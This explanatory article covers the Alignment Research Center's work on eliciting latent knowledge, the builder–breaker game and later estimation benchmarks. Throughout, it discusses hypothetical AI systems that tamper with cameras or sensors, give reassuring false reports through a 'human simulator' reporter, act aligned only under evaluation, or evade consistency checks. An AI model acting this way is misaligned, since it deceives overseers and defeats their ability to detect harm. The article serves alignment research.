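# How the Alignment Research Center has defined success, from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

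## The Alignment Research Center and the problem it set out to solve

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems that try to do what people want. Most of its work is mathematical theory. Its researchers look for training methods that would stay safe even for systems much more capable than people. Since 2021 they have published descriptions of what would count as success, without yet having such a method.

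Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to his personal web page, *AI alignment*, he began working there in March 2021, two months after he left OpenAI's safety team. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, published on 27 April, Christiano (2021) said he was now working full-time on "a new non-profit focused on intent alignment research". Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it. On its website, ARC describes its aim as training models to be helpful and honest, because powerful models that tried to manipulate and deceive people could do great harm.

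In December 2021, according to its *ARC is hiring!*, the Alignment Research Center had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more early the next year. ARC Evals, a separate group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, later left to become an independent non-profit, which took the name METR on 4 December 2023. The theory group remained at ARC. Jacob Hilton is its vice-president of research, and Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026 after a period away. A visitor who spent two weeks with the group in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, even among AI safety organisations.

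### Why ordinary training might fail

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a text or an image is turned into numbers, which pass through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The weights determine how strongly each number counts. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples and compute a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the engineers repeat this process many times. They choose the loss and the examples, but they do not choose how the finished model achieves a low loss, and they usually do not know how it does so.

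This gap worries ARC because two models can have the same loss and still behave differently on inputs that the training examples did not cover. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to a video that people like. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. The prediction model correctly predicted the misleading video, so the information that something was wrong must be somewhere in its computation. ARC calls the problem of extracting that information eliciting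 latent knowledge, or ELK.

An obvious remedy is to add a part that answers questions, which ARC calls the reporter, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer these cases perfectly. The direct translator turns the prediction model's own information into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. On the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the system's plans are too complicated for people to follow, and there nobody can supply trustworthy answers to train on. If the people who label the easy cases make mistakes, the human simulator copies the mistakes and so scores better in training than the direct translator.

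None of this establishes that training *will* produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wrote only that it was not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) later proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem does not estimate how often such training goes wrong, and it does not rule out methods that also examine a model's inner workings, the kind ARC has come to pursue.

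The second worry is that models may behave well because they are under observation. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, points out that developers can build training environments that penalise bad behaviour, but that this may produce models that still pursue reward and take more care to avoid the penalty. A model with an ambitious long-term goal of its own could look even better, because if it recognised that people were evaluating it, it would do whatever made it look aligned, and further training would reinforce that. ARC's website states that modern techniques would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, though it adds that practitioners may adapt in time. Christiano's estimate is more modest, a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks that developers could fail by badly applying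 methods that were sound in principle, but ARC's research is not aimed at that risk.

### Why the worst case

In its December 2021 hiring notice, ARC asked for strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models turned out to work internally. Given these odds, it would also be reasonable to work only on improving existing methods, and most alignment researchers do roughly that.

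Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they think a method that relies on people understanding what an AI system is doing may stop working very soon after the system surpasses people in some important area. It may be hard to study the failure, or even get clear warning of it, until it is close, and if AI is advancing quickly there may be no time to invent a replacement. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, adds that it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher who insists on the worst case can discard bad ideas fast and work with very simple imaginary models.

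The obvious objection is that these imaginary models are too simple. No real network is likely to reason by simulating physics at a low level or by deducing things from a list of axioms, as some of Christiano's imaginary models do. He replied that powerful models will take at least some steps that resemble such simple reasoning, and that he had not seen any alignment scheme that worked *because* a model was big and messy. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers a scheme that fails on the simple cases. It is weaker against the possibility that real networks share some helpful feature that nobody has thought to put into the simple cases. ARC acknowledges this possibility on its website, where it says its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

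In the technical sense, a worst-case guarantee covers every member of some class, including the one an opponent would pick to make the method fail. An average-case guarantee is weaker, because it covers only average performance over members drawn at random, and the method can still do badly on a few. ARC has applied these terms to different classes. In its ELK work, the class consists of the ways a trained model might turn out to think. In its work since 2025, the class is usually the possible settings of a network's weights, and an average-case result means that a method does well on average over networks with random weights. Training moves the weights far from random, so such a result does not carry over to a trained network without further work.

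### Expected values and random sampling

Much of ARC's later work concerns how often a model does a certain thing. The answer depends on the input distribution, which gives each possible input a probability. The distribution might make all strings of 100 bits equally likely, or it might describe the messages that people send to a chatbot. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the distribution, with each input weighted by its probability. If the quantity is 1 when the model's output is catastrophic and 0 when it is not, its expected value is the probability of a catastrophic output.

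Nobody can run a model on all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so the average output is usually estimated by random sampling: draw *k* inputs from the distribution, run the model on each and average the results. The typical error of that estimate is σ/√*k*, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs, a measure of how widely they spread. *Problem setup*, the guide to a contest that ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, objects that the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*k*. An answer ten times as accurate therefore takes a hundred times as many runs, and reducing the error to a fraction ε of σ takes about 1/ε² runs.

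The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The standard deviation of the output is about 0.5, so the typical error after 10,000 runs is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, half the size of the gap.

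Rare events are much harder to estimate. ARC's researchers imagine a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three separate conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and someone who ran the model and counted would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with roughly three million runs in all, and multiply. This method depends on the conditions being independent. If they tended to occur together, the product could be far too low, so whoever makes the estimate has to establish from the model's structure that they do not.

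ARC calls an estimate mechanistic when someone deduces it from a model's structure in this way, without assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one staff member's personal account, gives the rule of thumb that one should never conclude from a low loss on 100 random inputs that the average loss is low. Statisticians often draw that conclusion, and for most purposes they are right to. The rule is meant for a model that might behave well on every input its developers check but badly on a rare one they never draw.

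### Proof and plausible argument

ARC has never made mathematical proof its standard for safety. A proof settles a question if its assumptions hold, while a plausible argument gives a reason to expect an answer that further facts may overturn. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he did not expect "to literally have a proof-of-safety", and that the best one could hope for was some convincing arguments followed by years in which people looked for a plausible way the method could fail and found none.

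A plausible argument can give a numerical estimate without being a proof. The staff account uses the example of estimating what fraction of the whole numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three). If one treats each number as an independent coin toss between even and odd, the estimate is a half. Mathematicians have proved that the two outcomes are equally common in the long run, but nobody has proved that different numbers are independent in this respect, so the estimate rests partly on an assumption. ARC believes that where such an assumption fails, some further argument will explain why and correct the estimate. Much of ARC's later theory depends on this belief about mathematics in general.

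### Tests, definitions and benchmarks

A research group can say in advance what it is looking for in several ways, and they are not equally easy to check.

ARC's *test for proposals* is a builder–breaker game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible case in which it fails. The game can rule out a proposal on paper, but a proposal that survives may still have flaws that the people attacking it did not find. Christiano and colleagues relied on human judgement to decide whether a proposal had failed, because they had no formal definition of what a model "knows" and did not expect one until someone solved the problem. They thought this good enough because the proposals so far had failed in ways that nobody would dispute. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the ELK report, one of the authors defended the choice for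 the same reason but allowed that precise definitions might help in finding a solution.

When the goal is a *definition to be found*, researchers lack the concept itself. They list the properties it should have and look for a mathematical object that has them all. It is hard for this search to fail outright, because they can always weaken a property and continue, but it can stall. According to the staff account, nobody has managed to turn ARC's hope of detecting outputs produced for the wrong reasons into a well-defined conjecture.

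A *measurable benchmark* fixes a task, a budget and a score, so outsiders can check the result. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced one in 2026 in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. Contestants receive a network's weights and must estimate its average outputs more accurately than they could by running it on a comparable number of random inputs. The contest's weakness is its relevance, since it uses networks with random weights. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that these were chosen because they are tractable, while trained networks, the ultimate goal, are "remarkably hard".

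Over five years ARC has moved by and large from the game towards the benchmark. In early 2024, in the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, it described its work as formalising explanations of what neural networks do. By late 2025 it had adopted the goal of outperforming random sampling, which its researchers considered more concrete than their earlier goals. The main standards, in order, are these:

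- **2021:** Christiano rejects any alignment algorithm if he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to severe misalignment or costs too much to compete.
- **December 2021:** in the builder–breaker game for ELK, a single counterexample defeats a training strategy.
- **2022:** ARC looks for a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that turns a mathematical expression and heuristic arguments about it into an estimate, and lists formal properties it should have.
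- **2022:** mechanistic anomaly detection must flag an output that arises for a different reason from the model's normal behaviour.
- **2024:** surprise accounting scores an explanation in bits, adding its own length to the surprise that remains once one has it.
- **2024:** low probability estimation asks for the chance of an output too rare to turn up in samples.
- **2025:** the computational no-coincidence conjecture is a mathematical claim about circuits that a proof or a refutation could settle.
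- **November 2025:** under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as random sampling at equal cost.
- **2026:** the White-Box Estimation Challenge opens the comparison with sampling to outside contestants, for networks with random weights.

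## The builder–breaker test in the 2021 report

Christiano was already working this way before ARC described it as a game. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that he alternated between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The first algorithm he examined there was training on human feedback. In his failure story, a system like the SmartVault has a prediction model that comes to understand the world better than the people who rate the videos. Some plans then gain control of computers in ways nobody can see, and make the cameras show false footage that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain. He rejected human feedback as a worst-case solution because he could find no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world.

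By December 2021 Christiano and colleagues had turned this habit into a game with a builder, a breaker and a fixed order of moves. They describe it as essentially the method of the earlier post, adapted to ELK, and relate it to one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, set out in 2015. Unlike him, they do not claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method, and they are more willing to accept counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. They use the game roughly as mathematicians use proof and scientists use experiment.

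### The vault and the reporter

The SmartVault combines the prediction model, or predictor, with a second model that learns to predict how people would rate the predicted footage, and a search procedure that looks for actions that lead to a high rating. People can follow the simplest action sequences from start to finish, but they have to judge the complicated ones by the predicted video alone.

The owner could install more cameras or send someone to look at the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan may defeat the extra sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding them is competing with the system that is supposed to guard the diamond. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself. The owner could also refuse to use any AI system that picks plans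 people cannot understand. But if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone may have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

ARC's alternative is to ask the predictor questions. The predictor outputs only video, so the builder attaches the reporter as a second output that shares all the computation the predictor uses to model what is happening. If the reporter answers that the diamond is no longer on its pedestal, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

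### The first round

Each round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a possible situation in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible. This can mean asking for more and more detail until the case contradicts itself, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

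If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy, though often the builder first revises the description of the good reporter.

In the first round, the builder proposes to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI system operates the vault, so people can understand everything it does from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The builder hopes that if the reporter answers correctly in these cases, it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

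The breaker then describes a test case, specifying only how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data reach their answers, since most other facts about the imaginary world have no bearing on whether the strategy works. In the test case both use a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for some feature of the world and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node comes with the probabilities of its possible values given the nodes it depends on. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the proposed actions, works out the probabilities for all the other nodes, and reads off the rest of the video. The predictor is still an ordinary neural network, and the breaker supposes that the arithmetic inside it happens to amount to this calculation.

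The builder answers with the direct translator. Each node in the human net should correspond to some function of the predictor's nodes. For example, the human net might have a node for the diamond's location, which can be "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching human value. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what these functions are, or even why they should exist. They only need some test cases where it is clear how the translator should behave.

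The breaker answers with the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, feeds them into a copy of the human net, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose that for a certain complicated plan a person would put the chance of a theft covered by a perfect fake at 1 in 1,000, and would otherwise expect the diamond to be safe. The video shows a diamond either way, so it tells the person nothing and the probability that the diamond is safe stays at 99.9%. The human simulator says yes, the diamond is there. If the predictor's own nodes make it 99% likely that a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake, the direct translator says no. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

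The training data contain no such plans. Every training label is the answer a person gives after seeing a video and its actions. The human simulator outputs that answer, so its error is zero on every example. The direct translator outputs the answer that follows from the predictor's own information. Because people are right about every training example, the two answers match there, and the direct translator's error is also zero. The loss depends only on these errors, so it is identical for the two reporters, and more examples of the same kind cannot change that. Only an example on which the two answers differ could separate the reporters, and whoever labelled it correctly would have to know more than a person learns from the video and the actions.

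Christiano and colleagues limit the breaker with two assumptions. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes, which helps the builder because mistakes would favour the human simulator. They defend this assumption by arguing that there are many plausible ways to reduce errors and that the problem seems hard enough even with perfect labels. They also ignore absurd reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity would remove them.

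At step five the builder has no argument that gradient descent would choose the translator, so the breaker wins. The breaker only has to show that gradient descent could choose the simulator, not that it would. If it did choose the simulator, the reporter would give reassuring answers about a plan that fooled the camera, and the search procedure would again favour tampering.

### What the breaker must show

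The breaker must do more than describe a reporter that makes mistakes. A model cannot report what it does not know, and people may disagree about whether some answers are mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the breaker to argue for three things.

The model has to understand the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. If it can predict what people say about diamonds and about things being "in the room", it understands enough to answer whether the diamond is in the room.

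Its answer has to be *unambiguously wrong*. This usually means that the question is about something concrete that people understand, and that the situation is a central case of it. For example, quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a central case of undetectable robbery, but replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not.

The model also has to *know that its answer is wrong*. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen. For example, if the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a convincing fake will be in its place, it very likely has the information that the real one is gone. Christiano and colleagues add some more detailed signs. For instance, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question,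 and the model's predictions should be good because of that feature. They do not offer these signs as a definition. The model in a breaker's case could show all of them without really knowing, and the builder would be free to argue this.

The second condition excludes many cases, such as one in which a man called Bob is asked for a random number between 1 and 10 and says seven. If tiny machines in his brain had influenced the choice, a reporter that attributed it to chance would still pass, because people have no better explanation for a random choice. The condition is met if Bob is asked for the capital of France and says Paris, but machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls such facts. People would normally say that he answered Paris because he learned it at school, and here that explanation would be plainly false.

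Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK and think that solving it may be enough to deploy AI safely. They argue that if the world is going well, nobody needs to settle borderline cases about whether people are alive and healthy, because something has already gone wrong once that is unclear. They acknowledge that, under this restriction, a strategy can survive the builder–breaker game and still give doubtful answers to borderline questions, but they would regard a strategy with no clear-cut failures as a promising step.

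### What a solution may cost

An honest reporter must also be practical to train and run. Christiano and colleagues start from what they call the unaligned benchmark, which is the type of model, loss and training procedure that somebody would use if they ignored alignment. A solution has to supply a changed model that does the same task and can also answer questions. Training it must take a similar amount of computation, and the finished model must run in a similar time and do about as well on the original task when nobody asks it anything. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that it would matter less as models got bigger.

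The report makes this demand because of the same concern about incentives that led it to reject doing without systems like the SmartVault. If the honest version costs many times more than the ordinary one, some developers will use the ordinary one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives two grounds for rejecting an algorithm, that it is uncompetitive or that it is severely misaligned. Neither document sets a limit on the extra cost. Christiano says it "really matters" whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much, but that researchers would have to find this out by experiment.

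The demand is hard to apply on paper because it sets no number, and in practice it favours the breaker, who needs only a plausible reason why the extra cost might be large. In one of the later rounds, a strategy that uses AI assistants to extend human knowledge fails because its extra cost might be large. Someone who thought governments or companies would pay heavily for safety could accept that strategy and still agree with ARC about everything else.

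### What it means to survive the game

Christiano and colleagues hoped that the game would end in one of two ways, and were optimistic about making significant progress towards one or the other by the end of 2022. The builder might find a solution that appeared to work on paper and was therefore ready to test in practice. Or the breaker might find a test case that defeated every algorithm the team could think of and undermined their intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano had already described the second outcome as a kind of "victory condition" in *My research methodology*. He reasoned that if he could combine his failure stories into one general account of why alignment might be impossible, he would learn what further assumptions about the world any working approach would need.

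A counterexample that holds up shows, though not by formal proof, that a strategy fails the worst-case test. If nobody finds one, that is evidence for the strategy, but its strength depends on who looked and how hard. A commenter under Christiano's post compared the method to a technique for writing programs automatically. The goal is to establish that some proposal is safe in every plausible world. One picks a proposal, looks for a world in which it fails, adds that world to a list, and then looks for a proposal that is safe in every world on the list. When the problem is fully formal, the search for a failing world can show definitively that there is none, which proves the claim. In ARC's game, people do this search, and the most they can report is that they could not think of a failing world.

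How much the test shows depends on how good people are at thinking of failures. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why cryptography, where carefully analysed systems still get broken, had not made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that in his experience theorists can usually describe a hypothetical attack on a practical system fairly easily, and that such attacks succeed mainly because nobody made preventing them a priority. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. If he is right, a determined breaker's failure to find a problem is good evidence. But cryptographers have had many real systems and attacks to learn from, and nobody in 2021 had a predictor that understood the world much better than people do.

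Both sides also stay informal for as long as they can. The builder usually begins with a broad idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Christiano expected failure stories to become easier to tell as an algorithm became more concrete, so a proposal's survival is weak evidence until the algorithm is precise.

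Vague counterexamples can be mistaken too. One story in Christiano's post involved an AI system that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He concluded that a more complicated version of the story still presented the difficulty, but he discovered the error in the first version only by filling in details. Christiano and colleagues accept vague counterexamples as a mathematician accepts an informal proof, on the understanding that someone could make it precise if necessary. They write that if a vague counterexample turned out to have no precise version, they would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

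Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the method, doubted he could use it himself because he could not tell which failure stories counted. He pointed out that one can tell the same story about any algorithm: its designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arose. If that were enough, every proposal would fail and the test would be useless. Christiano answered that this is only the start of a story. The breaker must then explain which features of the rule and the circumstance lead to disaster, and keep adding detail until the story either contradicts something or seems plausible enough. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. A verdict therefore depends on the breaker's judgement as well as imagination, and a reader who does not share that judgement cannot easily check the verdict.

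### For and against the worst case

Christiano and colleagues defend the worst-case standard partly because they fear that a method may fail when no time is left to replace it. They also think the standard helps their research. It lets them study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show, and if any strategy can win the game, it leaves them fewer strategies to search through. They share the common complaint among machine-learning researchers that alignment theory has poor feedback, but think the game provides some. When they try to make an idea precise and cannot, they count that as a failure and learn from it.

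The test assumes that a builder could in principle win. Many people told Christiano that this was impossible, since any algorithm must go badly wrong under some conditions. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he replied with an analogy to software. If unzipping a malicious file causes a computer to record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, the unzipping program is at fault, and a properly written one could have prevented this whatever the file contained. He thinks an AI system that searches for ways to kill its makers is the same sort of failure. He would not say this of a bridge, because he sees no reason why anyone should be able to design one that stands up in the worst case. This distinction is central to the disagreement, because someone who thinks aligning an AI system is more like building a bridge will expect the breaker to win every round and will learn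 little from the test. Christiano called his own view a "soup of optimistic intuitions" and gave it about even odds.

The objection that imaginary models are unrealistic also applies to the Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues agree that no real model will reason only by inference in one large net. They reply that the case is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy that claims to work in every case has to work in this one, however unlikely it is. They also report finding similar counterexamples in the other simple cases they tried. They add that it would be strange for a reporter to work on messy real models but fail here, where it is fairly clear what an honest reporter would do. They grant that messiness could delay a method's failure. In what they call a caricature, a method that fails once a predictor's Bayes net reaches 10⁹ parameters might keep working on a realistic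 model until it had 10¹². Such a method would still fail the builder–breaker test, though a developer might well find it very useful.

This leads to the complaint that ARC discards possible solutions too early. ARC's researchers thought the first strategy might well work, for example, but gave it up because of one imaginary case. They replied in part that a strategy that loses the game can still be useful. They wrote that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored and would probably play a role in a practical attempt at alignment, and that knowing how a strategy could fail helps experimenters decide what to measure. This is a good defence of the game as a source of ideas but a weaker defence of its verdicts, because a strategy that would fail in one conceivable world gets the same result as one that would fail in nearly all of them. Christiano did not want the whole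 field to work this way. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel.

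## How ELK proposals failed the test, in the report and in the prize contest

The first proposal could produce the human simulator because every training label came from a person who saw only the video and the actions. Christiano and colleagues first looked for richer data on which the human simulator would make mistakes. When the breaker defeated those attempts, they looked for penalties that would favour the direct translator even if both reporters answered every training question correctly.

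### Better training data

In the second round, a trusted person operates the vault's machinery by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the example. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and plans an attack using number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and has a higher loss. The direct translator answers correctly if the predictor has detected the attack.

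The breaker replies with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, rather than imitating any particular observer. In effect, it checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. The operator planned the attack with ordinary human concepts, so this reporter can recognise it. It fails only where the predictor also misses the tampering, and the direct translator fails there too, so no training example favours the translator. Later, the vault's AI system might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. Nothing in the human net represents that fact, so the reporter answers that all is well.

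Because people lack some of the predictor's concepts, the builder next tries to supply them. AI assistants help people form hypotheses, run experiments and understand the results, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". Researchers have proposed several ways to keep such assistants honest, including debate and iterated amplification. The core idea is to split a task into parts small enough for a person to check directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works. An operator with the assistants' help can then carry out attacks that the original human net cannot represent, and a reporter limited to that net will mislabel them.

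The new counterexample concerns computation. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, while people extend theirs by steps they can understand, and there is no reason to expect both methods to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train. An acceptable solution can use only slightly more computation than the unaligned system, so the breaker can suppose that this limit is reached before people have learned everything the predictor knows. The bad reporter then does its inference in the best human net that could be built within the limit.

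The builder next proposes giving people the advantage of gradient descent through a speculative method called imitative generalization. A model learns how well people, with their assistants, would predict the video after any given change to their Bayes net. A search then finds the change that gives the best predictions. If this works, people end up with the best net that any method could find within the budget, and the operator can label examples that the previous bad reporter would get wrong.

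The builder hopes that the search will add facts about transistors and keep concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best net doesn't use those concepts at all. Someone who adopted it could predict the video very well but not know how to use the net to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

### Ontology identification

This last counterexample is less final than it looks, because people may be able to understand such a net once they have it, even if they could not discover it by doing science. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand over the program. Working out its rules from inside might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the program running, people might find out within a few years which parts of it correspond to tables and people. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody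 hit on it. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for *any* net, which they wanted to do so that they could train a reporter to match it. If they instead searched for a reporter that fitted the labelled examples, they might get a human simulator again.

They call this remaining problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence.

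In the standard example of mismatched concepts, people think about solid objects and the AI system models the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for building examples but do not think it very likely. An AI system might also use higher-level concepts than people do, for example by predicting events from laws of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level. Researchers can recognise some of the computations inside large language models but cannot recognise many others, and the models might become harder to understand as they improve.

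Ontology identification is only part of ELK. A predictor might do more than inference, for instance by learning to run its own goal-directed searches. Christiano and colleagues had a rough hope for handling such cases but could not judge it until they understood ontology identification better. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. If it is 5%, a strategy that survived every round described here would still leave most of the problem unsolved.

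### Penalising the reporter

The remaining strategies are based on how a reporter works as well as on its answers. The builder adds a regulariser, a loss term that penalises some feature of the model. If both reporters answer all the training questions correctly, training should favour the one with the lower penalty. The builder therefore needs a feature that the human simulator always has more of.

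**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain the entire human net. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, so it seems simpler. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The translator may then have to grow, while the simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human net. To count the people in a room, for example, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and then solid bodies. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they expect other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and the human's to have the same effect.

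**Running time.** The simulator should take longer to run than the translator, because it has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Looking things up in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes could be slow, but the builder can reply that inference can be extremely hard, and a simulator that does its best would have to keep computing while the translator reuses the predictor's work. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require hard inference. Adding an encrypted message to the scene would not help the builder, because neither reporter could read it. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, since somebody might design a dataset that gave the translator a large enough advantage.

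**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor works out the final video last. The simulator needs that video, but the translator can often answer before then. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads.

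The breaker imagines a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera, so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft itself is still uncertain. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond is safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty can favour it.

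One proposal penalises reporters that would work with many different predictors. The direct translator depends on details of one predictor. It might, for example, check whether node 38 equals node 187, and it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the nodes. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors and the builder penalises it. The breaker responds with a reporter that memorises what its predictor should look like, behaves as a human simulator when it finds a match, and otherwise outputs nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. Memorising would make the reporter more complex if the predictor took long to describe, but a predictor with a huge net may have a short description, just as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms.

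**Inconsistency across inputs.** People could also compare a reporter's answers across similar situations. If tampering is obvious in one of two nearly identical cases and invisible in the other, a reporter that mentions it only in the first is probably simulating a person. The human simulator treats every input separately, so such comparisons might catch it. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent under every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would settle what is true. They also think that in some possible worlds it would need less computation than honest translation. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

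Each penalty forced the breaker to add another assumption, such as an enormous predictor with a short description, or human inference that is easy to do well. The worst-case rule affects the verdict here, because a predictor that met all of these assumptions might be rare. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the penalties at least made it harder for the bad reporter to win and reduced the number of situations in which it would.

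### Proposals from outside

Several readers proposed their own strategies in response to the report. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* addresses four of them, which rely on the hopes that some further sensor or experiment would expose any tampering and that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. The post claims only that these strategies could fail, and puts the burden on the builder to show that they can't.

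The owner could leave some sensors out of the model's prediction task and show their readings to the people who label the data. But a human simulator could predict those readings too, perhaps by finding the sensors or by inferring their locations from the owner's past behaviour. The owner could instead train a model to predict the reading of any sensor described to it, including sensors that nobody has built. But the model may know that no such sensor exists, and might then treat the description as a sign that something odd is going on, which would make its prediction useless.

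An AI system might also propose an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty, but someone may already have compromised the instruments that would record the result. The experiment could also do the tampering itself, and so produce evidence of trouble in a room where there had been none. Measuring how short a series of actions is enough to make a room look suspicious might help, but this can fail when the tampering is extensive. In the post's example, an AI system that has tampered for 10*N* + 100 steps needs *N* steps to undo its work. A 200-step attempt takes 10 steps to undo, so the room rightly looks suspicious. A 3,100-step attempt takes 300 steps to undo, which is longer than it takes to tamper with an untouched room, so the most thoroughly compromised room would look safest.

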